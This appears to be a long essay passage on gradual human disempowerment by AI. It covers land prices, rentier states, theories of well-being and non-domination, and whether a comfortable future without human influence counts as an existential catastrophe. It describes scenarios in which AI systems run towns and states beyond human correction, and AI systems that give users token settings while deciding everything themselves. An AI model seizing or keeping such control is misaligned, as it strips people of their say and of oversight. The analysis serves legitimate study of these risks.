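People are fabulously rich by today's standards. But nobody can manufacture much more land, so they have to bid for it against AI systems and the companies that AI systems run. Let Y be total income, L the amount of land and s the human share of income, and suppose that everyone spends the same fraction a of their income on land. The price per unit of land is then aY/L. People spend asY, which buys

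asY ÷ (aY/L) = sL.

They can afford 7.7 per cent of the land. The price of land has risen 9,100-fold, and their incomes only 700-fold.

Total output has cancelled out, so faster growth does not help people buy more land or anything else in fixed supply. How much of these they can buy depends on their share. Growth does affect how many manufactured goods they can buy. If output grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 20, people could still afford 7.7 per cent of the land, but their income would have fallen to about a fifth of its original level.

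The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the human share keeps falling and that AI buyers want land as much as people do.

| Assumption | Land that people can afford after 50 years |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.7% |
| AI buyers spend a tenth of the fraction that people spend on land | 45% |
| AI buyers spend ten times the fraction that people spend | 0.8% |
| The human share stops falling after 20 years | 36% |

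The example also assumes that people must buy or rent their land on the open market. If they already own it, they can stay where they are, and rising prices make them richer. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to owners of natural resources. If people kept all the natural resources and that figure held, their share of income could never fall below 5 per cent, but in the example it does so within 60 years. For the example to continue past that point, people would have to sell their land or lose it.

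Duvenaud describes one way people might lose their material comfort. He imagines a family living in luxury on one acre, having accepted that it no longer has a place in the economy. Over time, the government or the surrounding society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the energy and sunlight that sustain a few human brains on that acre could support millions of virtual beings. A tax based on the land's best possible use would have much the same effect as confiscation, since the family could not pay it.

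Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about energy and raw materials. They add that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need once human customers account for very little of total spending. A person could then have plenty of money and find that nobody makes replacement parts for the local waterworks. I think this is less likely than the squeeze on land, at least while people have 700 times today's income, because somebody would surely sell them the parts.

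Duvenaud expects people to enjoy their "luxury apartments" for a long time while the machine economy grows, until some basic resource becomes scarce. Trammell and Patel likewise think that the resource share may stay low for a long time, although it would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Even if the economy grows many times over before then, that might take fairly few years, since an economy growing at 20 per cent a year doubles in under four. Beren thinks the outcome depends on how far people and AI systems want the same resources, and on whether it is easier for AI systems to expand elsewhere than to price people out.

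People might hope for goodwill, because if the economy were 9,100 times larger, whoever controlled it could give humanity an income equal to today's entire world output for about 0.01 per cent of the total. A critic of Davidson's post doubted that the low cost would be enough, because wealthy owners or governments might prefer to spend the resources on other things, such as simulations of humanity's greatest moments, than on ordinary humans. Davidson replied that the critic might not appreciate how cheap it would be to support everyone now alive, even if each person could have up to eight children, though a stricter limit would be necessary later. Supporting people would take very little of the economy's manufactured output but a good deal of its land and energy, so a donor might willingly give people the goods while moving them somewhere smaller.

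### Living on transfers

People without capital would depend on the state. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, which an automated economy would not need. Voters also tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages, so they might support heavier taxes on it.

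The main practical obstacle to taxing capital is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after at most a year at a 100 per cent return. Other countries can put pressure on tax havens today because most havens have small economies, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow all other countries and become too powerful to threaten.

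Land can't move abroad, so a government could always tax it. Trammell and Patel doubt that a tax on natural resources would do much to limit inequality, because it could not raise more than about 5 per cent of income. But keeping people comfortable takes far less money than making them equal. In the example above, 5 per cent of output after 50 years would be about 450 times today's world economy. A government that wanted to give everyone a luxurious life could easily afford it, even if nearly all mobile capital escaped its taxes.

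It is less certain whether the state would want to keep people comfortable. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says, and he thinks states would see citizens they no longer need as a burden. He compares people on a fixed basic income to baby birds cheeping for food, where every worm one bird gets leaves less for the others. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success rarely leaves them worse off. When they all share one fund, each group gains by persuading the government that other groups deserve less, and officials have to decide which ways of life to support. Duvenaud grants that people might instead join forces and demand a bigger fund.

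Wiblin suggested that people without jobs might instead become more influential, since they would have more time than ever to protest and AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate road blockades when most people have to be at work in the morning, but perhaps not when 30 or 40 per cent of the population can protest every day. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since they would no longer need to get to work.

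Trammell and Patel suggest a different source of bargaining power: people who are no longer needed for production might still be able to cause serious damage, for example by releasing an engineered virus. A society could find some milder way to let people keep enough of this power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym now that few jobs keep them fit. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that engineered viruses kill people and would barely affect a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to keep fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. The reply seems right to me, because governments do not usually respond to threats of this kind by giving people more generous benefits.

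Davidson's more practical proposal is to give people capital instead of an allowance. The state would tax AI once, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would have an income that did not depend on each year's budget. A later government could still confiscate the money, but it would have to do so openly, whereas it can let an allowance shrink by failing to raise it. The plan would work best if adopted while people still had leverage.

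### What oil states can tell us

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial model of a state that gets its income from AI. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial income from abroad for its resources or location. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the government and that only a few people help produce it. Giacomo Luciani argued that a government that does not need to tax its people faces weaker demands to answer to them.

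Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Greater dependence on oil exports predicted a lower democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. This held after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and pays the state less.

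Ross also tested explanations for the link between oil and weaker democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17 per cent. Countries with higher government spending were less democratic, as one would expect if rulers were buying support. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces. But the tax effect faded within two or three years, and the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxes had ever led people in that region to demand democracy.

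The effect was much smaller in rich countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

These results come largely from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their 2011 challenge on this problem. Using much longer historical records, they found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests they became more democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by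 Oil?* cites similar findings by Thad Dunning for Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still saw robust evidence for a narrower claim, that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. On that reading, oil money does more to keep existing dictatorships in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

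This research is mostly about political rights, so it provides little direct evidence about comfort. The Gulf monarchies are a more useful case. The export figures below are Ross's, for the mid-1990s.

| Country | Fuel exports as a share of GDP | Material position of citizens | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 46% | High incomes, free schooling and health care, no tax on wages | A ruling emir, who suspended the elected parliament in 2024 |
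| Qatar | 34% | Much the same | A ruling emir and no political parties |
| Saudi Arabia | 34% | Free schooling and health care, no tax on wages | A ruling monarchy and no national elections |
| Norway | 13% | High incomes and generous public services, with substantial taxes on wages | Free elections and a government that answers to parliament |

Kuwait and Qatar show that a state can keep its citizens comfortable for decades without giving them much say. This supports Davidson and Barnett's view that such an outcome is possible, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. Nigeria and Angola depended on oil about as heavily as Kuwait did in the 1990s, and most of their people were poor. Kuwait, however, had far more oil per citizen, and a highly productive AI economy would resemble it in having plenty of wealth for each person.

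Norway is L Rudolf L's best case, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Norwegians have leverage as well as comfort. The state still taxes their wages and relies on their work. Norway was also a settled democracy long before it found oil. Its example suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives helps, but it can't show whether those institutions would survive if nobody needed Norwegians any more.

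The Gulf states also depend on human work, but foreigners do much of it. They make up most of the population of Kuwait and Qatar and usually have far fewer rights than citizens. Their work has not given them much influence. Citizens live better, even though their work matters less, because the state recognises them as its own. So belonging to a state can protect people even when their usefulness would not. But the rulers of these states are human, with relatives, a religion and a reputation among the people they govern, and they still need loyal soldiers and officials. A state run by AI systems might not need anyone's loyalty. Oil production also takes up little land and does not compete with citizens for housing, whereas a growing machine economy might eventually compete for both.

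## What people lose when they are provided for but not in charge

Suppose the comfort is real and lasts. Ana lives in a town run by AI systems. She is healthy, has a large flat and close friends, and enjoys playing the cello. The systems decide what the schools teach, where the trains go and how much land the town may use. They never lie to the residents and they grant most requests, but no resident can overrule or replace them. People in a neighbouring town live just as well, but they make these decisions themselves and happen to make the same ones. Since the results are identical, anything Ana lacks that her neighbours have must come from who makes the decisions.

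### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonist theories hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Desire theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

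A hedonist would say that Ana has lost nothing unless the arrangement makes her unhappy. She may even be better off than her neighbours, who spend some of their evenings in council meetings. If she did resent the systems, they could undo the loss by getting her to stop minding. Some people will see that as a reason to reject hedonism, but a hedonist can reply that unhappiness is no longer a problem once someone has got over it.

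On a desire theory, whether Ana has lost anything depends on what she wants. If she only wants the trains to run on time, she has what she wants. If she wants the townspeople to govern themselves, she doesn't, and on the standard version of the theory this would be bad for her even if she wrongly believed that they did. Her granddaughter, who grows up in the same town, may never form that wish. The theory then implies that Ana has lost something and her granddaughter has not, even though they live in the same way. A defender could count only the desires that people would have after a free and well-informed upbringing. But every upbringing shapes what people want, including one in a democracy, so the defender has to explain which kinds of shaping mean that a desire shouldn't count.

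On an objective list theory, whether losing her say over the schools makes Ana worse off depends on what the list includes. She has friendship, knowledge and health. Many lists also include autonomy, but this usually means running one's own life, and Ana chooses her friends and how to spend her days. Her loss counts only if the list includes taking part in joint decisions, or achievements that change something, such as founding a school that the systems would reject. Achievement in general is not enough, because she can still master a difficult sonata.

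| | Ana wants self-government and knows she lacks it | Ana wants it and wrongly thinks she has it | Ana has never wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist theory | A loss only if it makes her unhappy | No loss | No loss |
| Desire theory | A loss | A loss | No loss, unless the theory corrects for her upbringing |
| Objective list that includes self-government | A loss | A loss | A loss |

None of these theories specifies how large the loss is. A person can also think Ana is treated worse without being worse off. A government that strikes a woman off the electoral roll wrongs her even if she never meant to vote and never finds out, but it is hard to describe this as harm to her welfare. Someone who thinks this can accept everything the hedonist says about Ana's life and still object to how her town works.

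### Mild despotism

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared something very like Ana's town. In the last part of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, he described a form of oppression so new that he could not find a name for it. He pictured citizens who lived apart from one another, absorbed in small pleasures, under a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would work willingly for their happiness but insist on being the only judge of what made them happy. Its authority would resemble that of parents, except that it would keep people in "perpetual childhood" instead of preparing them for adulthood.

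Tocqueville thought the damage would come through lack of practice. Rules would constantly stop people from acting, though they would seldom force them to do anything. After years of this, people would stop using their own will and gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. Elections would not fix this, because people who no longer govern themselves in anything would choose their rulers badly. He still thought elected guardians were "infinitely preferable" to guardians who answer to nobody, because a citizen who obeys an elected government can at least imagine that he is obeying himself, a consolation Ana does not have.

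Tocqueville's complaint may be wrong as a forecast about character. The Nordic states look after their citizens from nursery to old age, yet those citizens vote in large numbers and join many clubs and associations. The example is limited, since they control the state that looks after them. But AI systems might be good at keeping people's abilities alive. If Ana's teacher makes her practise the hard passages and argue about history, she may end up sharper than most people were in 1840, and much of Tocqueville's complaint would then no longer apply to her.

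Even if people kept their abilities, part of the objection would remain. Tocqueville objected to the relationship itself, writing that being forced to obey at all mattered more to him than whom he had to obey. Philip Pettit, whose idea of freedom Oberman borrowed for his measure of power, has developed this objection into a theory.

### A kind master

Pettit's standard example, which he described in a conversation published by Persuasion, comes from ancient Rome. A slave has a gentle master who lets him do almost anything and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered the slave unfree because he had a master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains that, in the Roman view, free people could choose as they wished across a standard range of choices, with the law's protection and regardless of what others wanted them to do. Pettit calls this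 freedom as non-domination.

This is exactly how the two towns differ, and it doesn't depend on Ana being unhappy or having grown feeble. She has the things she enjoys because the systems allow it. The theory still allows some delegation. In another of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. If he refuses to hand it over tonight, he is interfering with you, but on terms you set, so he is not your master. Ana's neighbours could let an AI system run their trains in the same way, on terms they set.

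But people who could interfere are everywhere. As Barnett noted, anyone's neighbours could gang up and rob them. If the mere ability to interfere makes someone unfree, nobody has ever been free, and Ana has lost nothing that people in the other town have. Pettit can reasonably answer that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised body, can dominate, and that a crowd which might organise one day is not yet an agent. But in several accounts of slow failure, power ends up with competing AI systems and institutions that nobody steers, so there may be no agent that dominates people. Rule by a few owners of AI, or by a single system, clearly counts as domination under Pettit's theory, but it is doubtful whether a drift in which people gradually lose their influence does.

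A second challenge is whether non-domination deserves so much weight. In 2023, Niko Kolodny questioned the role that Pettit and others give it in deciding what the state should do, and Pettit's 2026 paper is a reply. Someone with a chronic illness might prefer a kind master with a cure to full independence without one. Pettit's theory gives no grounds for calling that choice foolish, because it is a theory of freedom and people want other things too.

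### Real opportunities

The economist Amartya Sen judges how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. In his best-known example, a rich person who is fasting and a poor person who is starving eat equally little, but the rich person could eat. Similarly, a citizen who stays home on election day and a citizen whom the law bars from voting both fail to vote, but only the first could have voted. So the fact that many people ignore politics does not show that they would lose nothing if they could no longer take part.

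In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen disagreed with Pettit about dependence, using the example of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers or a public service take her wherever she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Her capability is the same in the second and third cases because she can go out equally well in both, but Pettit would say that in the second she depends on other people's goodwill. Sen accepted that this difference matters. But he objected that if a theory considers only such dependence, the woman counts as unfree in both the first and second cases, even though she is stuck indoors in one and able to go out in the other.

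The systems in Ana's town are like the helpers in the second case, so the capability approach can support either side of the argument. It explains why losing an unused vote is a loss, but it could easily rank Ana above almost everyone alive today, since she can travel, study, recover from illnesses that now kill people, and spend her days as she likes. Her ranking depends on how much weight political opportunities get relative to all the others. Sen refused to set a fixed list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach with him, wrote one that includes being able to take part effectively in political choices. In her version, having plenty of one capability cannot make up for lacking another, so Ana's freedom to travel would not compensate for her lack of political influence.

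### Machines that live for people

The most famous argument that a pleasant life can lack something is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like while they float in a tank. They would believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody manufactured.

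Nozick's result machine is much closer to Ana's town than his more famous experience machine, which better fits the deceived investors in Christiano's 2019 story. Ana is not in a tank, and her friends are real. The result machine produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. If Ana would have spent five years campaigning for a railway line and won, the machine builds the line and saves her the five years. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". He suggested that people want to live, in the active sense of the verb, and that no machine can do this for them. In 1989 he added that people want to actually change reality themselves and choose freely, not just appear to.

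Many people would gladly skip the five years of campaigning. Nozick's argument works better for some activities than for others. People want to enjoy their dinner themselves, but few insist on purifying their own drinking water. People disagree about whether governing a town is more like eating dinner or purifying water.

Critics have also argued that people might refuse the machine simply because it would change their lives. Many people prefer whatever they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried several versions of the scenario on first-year students, including one about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half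 in reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, then changed the stranger's choice so that both lives were equally happy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without cutting them off from the world.

| Survey | Choice | Share preferring the machine or pill |
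|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine yourself | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine, in a shorter version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill instead | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, when your real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, when your real life is as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger should choose the machine, which is much more enjoyable | 55% |
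| Rowland | A stranger should choose the machine, which is no more enjoyable | 10% |

Attachment to the status quo clearly affects the answers, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that this, together with dislike of risk, may explain the refusals. But the most striking comparison, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, overstates the evidence. It contrasts the 84 per cent who refuse to enter a machine with the 13 per cent who would leave one. The 13 per cent were 3 people out of 24, and all 24 had just been told that a prison cell awaited them outside. When the alternative was Monaco, half would leave. Staying with what one knows can also be sensible. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which they would lose by either entering or leaving a machine.

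Rowland's result suggests that most people value reality for its own sake, but would trade it for enough extra pleasure. Critics object that he did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. This was a poor design choice, though Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

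These surveys were designed to study reality, and they involve control only by accident. In an early version of his survey, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions, and 60 per cent thought the stranger should choose the machine. He later changed the text to say that people only felt as if they made their own decisions, and the figure was 55 per cent. The two groups answered in different years, and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Taking away real choice while leaving the feeling of it seems to have put off very few people.

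### What people pay for control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, tested more directly whether people value control for itself. One participant held the right to make a business decision and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Whoever then held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more money but made the project more likely to succeed. The first participant had to state the minimum effort they would require from the partner to give up the right. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to them.

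Each of those two options amounts to a lottery with known prizes and odds. Later in the session, participants put a price on the same two lotteries with no decision attached. If they cared only about money, the prices should have matched. On average, they put a price about 17 per cent higher on the lottery that came with giving up the right to decide. They had therefore required a better lottery before giving up that right, and the difference in price is how much they valued deciding for themselves.

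In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants estimate their own chance of answering one quiz question correctly and a partner's chance of answering another, then choose which of the two to bet on. Going by those estimates, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. Participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence does not explain this gap, because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, but it does explain some of people's preference for betting on themselves. In the paper's 2012 working version, participants chose themselves 20 per cent more often than people with accurate estimates would have, and about a third of that excess could be explained only by the wish for control.

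It is less clear what participants were paying for. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reviews related work which found that people also dislike having others affect their earnings. Perhaps they hate being at someone else's mercy more than they enjoy deciding, which would support Pettit more than Nozick. The paper also mentions people who refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could, but accepted them once they could slightly change the result. This is worrying for anyone who hopes people will defend their influence, because an AI system that let its users adjust a few settings might satisfy most of their wish for control while making nearly all of the real decisions itself.

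The percentages from these experiments are of little use for estimating how much money would compensate Ana for losing her say over her town. Taken literally, they imply that someone who would sacrifice 15 per cent of their income to stay in charge would also give up control for a rise of about 18 per cent, since 0.85 × 1.18 is roughly 1. Ana would then readily give up control in an economy that made her many times richer. But the sums in the experiments are small, and a participant who hands over one decision still makes the next one and stays in charge of everything else. Ana would give up all her future say over her town at once, including the chance to reconsider, and no laboratory can offer participants that trade.

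Some evidence suggests that the preference survives when more is at stake. In the experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz, people valued the right to decide more when more money depended on it. Outside the laboratory, the economist Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that the typical self-employed American with ten years in business earned about 35 per cent less than a comparable employee. A plausible reason is that people want to be their own boss, although excessive optimism about their business and income hidden from the tax office may also explain part of the gap.

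These decisions also concerned only people's own money, whereas Ana mostly lacks a share in joint decisions. In experiments, teams that agree easily often put almost no value on holding the decision right, but teams that quarrel value it very highly. Perhaps people care about joint control mainly when they expect to disagree. If so, residents who like everything the systems do would hardly miss their say until they wanted something different.

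### People who already have no say

A sceptic may doubt that Ana had any influence to lose. Cowen and Barnett both noted that individuals are already powerless, and voting research supports this. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people would give up much comfort to keep so small a chance.

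In the neighbouring town, by contrast, 10,000 voters decided by 6,000 to 4,000 to keep their hospital open. No single vote changed the result, but the hospital would have closed if 1,001 of the majority had switched sides, so the voters as a group had complete influence over it. In Ana's town, all 10,000 residents could change their minds and the systems would still decide whether the hospital stayed open. Checking the residents one at a time would miss this difference, because no individual in either town can change the outcome alone.

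| | Neighbouring town | Ana's town |
|---|---|---|
| One resident's influence over the town | Almost none | Almost none |
| Residents' joint influence over the town | Nearly complete | None |
| A resident's control over her own life | Considerable, and residents can defend it together | Considerable, for as long as the systems allow it |

Joint influence also lets individuals do more than vote. A nurse who wants to save the hospital can start a campaign and persuade 1,001 people. Most such campaigns fail, but they are how one person's opinion sometimes comes to matter. Tocqueville similarly argued that single citizens in a democracy are weak, but that when they form associations, the government cannot quietly push them aside.

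Being in charge matters for private life as well. Tocqueville wrote that he would have thought freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if people could be sure of having it in small matters without having it in great ones. He did not think they could. Ana may choose her own friends and working hours, but if the AI systems decided to ration visits or move her somewhere smaller, she and her neighbours could only ask them not to.

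The sceptic is still right that most people do nothing in their daily lives to steer civilisation, though accounts of slow failure sometimes read as though every citizen does and would be reduced to a pet. Many people have little collective influence either. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 72 per cent of the world's population as living under autocracies in 2024, and members of a permanently outvoted minority can be nearly as powerless in a democracy.

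Many would gain control over their own lives, too. A warehouse worker whose scanner times her toilet breaks has very little say over her day. If machines took over the warehouse and she received a secure income, she could decide when to get up, where to live and what to learn. The exchange might be good for her even if we value freedom more than comfort, and people who have never had a job like hers should be cautious about disagreeing.

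The influence Ana would lose is easier to see in a crisis than on an ordinary day. In the autumn of 1989, East Germans had no free elections, and no single marcher in Leipzig would have been missed. But the government fell, partly because it could not count on its soldiers and police to fire on so many of their fellow citizens. Ana's neighbours could also fill the streets, but the AI systems that run their town would not depend on people who might refuse to fire on them.

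## Whether a comfortable future without human influence is an existential catastrophe

Ana's descendants would inherit her position, and there could be a great many of them. This section judges their loss by considering a hypothetical "household future," in which ten billion people live on Earth in lasting prosperity. Every family runs its own household, but nobody can ever steer anything beyond it, alone or together. AI systems direct everything else on Earth and in every part of the universe that spacecraft can reach.

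The description leaves out what the AI systems do with the stars. They might cover other planets with mindless machinery, or with beings who live better than any human ever has. Much of the dispute over whether the household future is an existential catastrophe comes from this omission, and the rest comes from people using "existential catastrophe" in different ways.

### Definitions based on potential

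*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that it kills its victims or permanently leaves them with far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, as permanent enslavement is for a people. Comfort does not change this, because a humane prison can still hold someone for life. But whether an outcome is terminal does depend on what people aspire to. In the household future, residents who want only a pleasant home have one, while those who hoped to see humanity spread to other stars have lost that hope for good.

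Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, people survive but never develop into posthumanity, a civilisation with far greater abilities than ours.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably drifts until the things we value have gone, or survive only to a tiny degree.

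The household future could fit any of Bostrom's categories except a bang. It resembles a crunch because its people will never develop further. Bostrom's example of a crunch is the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where nearly everyone is content. If a badly programmed superintelligence imposed the arrangement, it would be a shriek. If competition brought it about over many years, it would be a whimper, which is the closest match to slow failure. Bostrom warned that a whimper might play out slowly and still depend on choices people make early on.

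In 2013 Bostrom redefined existential catastrophe as either the early end of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a severe and lasting loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. He also introduced the category of flawed realisation, in which a civilisation develops nearly all feasible technology but remains dismally and permanently flawed. One of his examples is an immensely rich world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. The household future differs from this example because ten billion people would still enjoy a tiny fraction of the wealth.

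AI systems that people built are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life too. If so, control could pass from humans to machines without destroying anything the 2013 definition covers. Toby Ord's 2020 definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he added that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Neither definition requires human control, so both leave room for a good future without it.

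### What to measure potential against

The word "potential" is vague. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers three possible meanings, and whether the household future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which one is used.

On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best possible future is still open, yet "existential catastrophe" should cover this kind of event. In the household future, the AI systems could still decide to build the best civilisation imaginable, and on this reading that possibility alone would preserve humanity's potential.

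Ord also suggested measuring potential by how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this because many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because people would not act well. For example, if everyone in a dictatorship did the best thing, the dictator would resign. For the household future, this measure gives opposite answers depending on whether AI systems count as part of humanity in Ord's broad sense. If they do, their best course of action would be to use the universe wonderfully, so the potential is intact. If they don't, people can achieve nothing outside their homes however well they behave, and the potential has shrunk to whatever the machines happen to produce.

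Greaves prefers to drop the word and use expected value. Take every way the future might go, multiply the value of each by its probability on the available evidence, and add the results. An existential catastrophe is then an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction, so the test is

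value expected before − value expected after > α × (value expected before − value if humanity died out at once)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

To apply the test with invented figures, let one unit be the value of ten billion prosperous people living on Earth for as long as Earth lasts, and let extinction be worth 0. Suppose that people who stayed in charge would have a 10 per cent chance of settling a million similar planets and would otherwise stay on Earth. The expected value of people staying in charge is then about 100,000 units. The household future always includes the one unit on Earth, but its total value depends on what the AI systems do elsewhere.

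| What fills the rest of the universe | Total value in units | Change in expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and no minds | 1 | −99.999% | Catastrophe |
| AI systems with modestly good lives | 30,000 | −70% | Catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if it is 90% |
| AI systems with excellent lives | 500,000 | +400% | The opposite of a catastrophe |
| AI systems that suffer | −200,000 | −300% | Catastrophe, and far worse than extinction |

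Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. An observer who could see only Earth could not tell which row of the table was true, because the ten billion people live equally well in every row.

Whether the household future is an existential catastrophe also depends on what people would have done with their influence. If they would have stayed on Earth, the expected value beforehand was about one unit, and nothing is lost in the household future even if lifeless machinery fills the rest of the universe. Someone who thinks humans will never leave the solar system should therefore be much less worried about this kind of loss than someone who expects them to settle the galaxy.

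Adding up planets in this way assumes totalism, the view that the world is better when it contains more good lives. Greaves notes that on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is less clear how bad even extinction would be. Nobody is worse off because a distant planet stays empty, since the people who might have lived there never exist. Someone who holds such a view could think the household future is bad for the people in it and still see no catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

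Under totalism, the household future in the first row of the table is worth one unit out of 100,000, so it is almost exactly as bad as extinction. Most people would object to ranking ten billion happy lives so close to a dead planet. A totalist can reply that ten billion good lives are still an enormous difference, which looks small only compared with what else was possible. Even so, the term "existential catastrophe" would cover both a future in which everyone has died and one in which everyone has a comfortable income, and people who hear only the term can't know which is meant.

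### A loss without a date

Greaves's preferred definition is about events, and a slow failure has no decisive event. Suppose AI systems take over a hundred public functions one at a time, and each handover destroys 5 per cent of the remaining expected value. After the last one, only about 0.6 per cent of the original value is left. But no single handover came close to destroying half, so none was an existential catastrophe under this definition.

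Greaves discusses an alternative that would count the hundred handovers as a catastrophe. It compares the expected value at two dates and counts a catastrophe if a large fraction has disappeared in between. It uses objective chances, meaning the probabilities in a good theory of how societies work, whether or not anyone knows them. Greaves leans towards using people's evidence instead, because it is hard to decide which theory the chances should come from. For slow failures, though, comparing two dates seems worth that difficulty.

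People may also find out about the loss only after it has happened. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else still rationally hopes to overthrow it. She thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and that discovering the truth later would only be bad news. In the same way, people might lose control decades before they notice, because they are still holding elections whose results no longer matter.

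Her preferred definition has a related weakness, which she calls the problem of old catastrophes. Once people know they have lost control, their expectations already include the loss, so the takeover makes no further difference to expected value and no longer looks like a catastrophe. One solution is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened. This matters a great deal in a slow failure, where each generation may compare its prospects with the last generation's and find that very little has changed.

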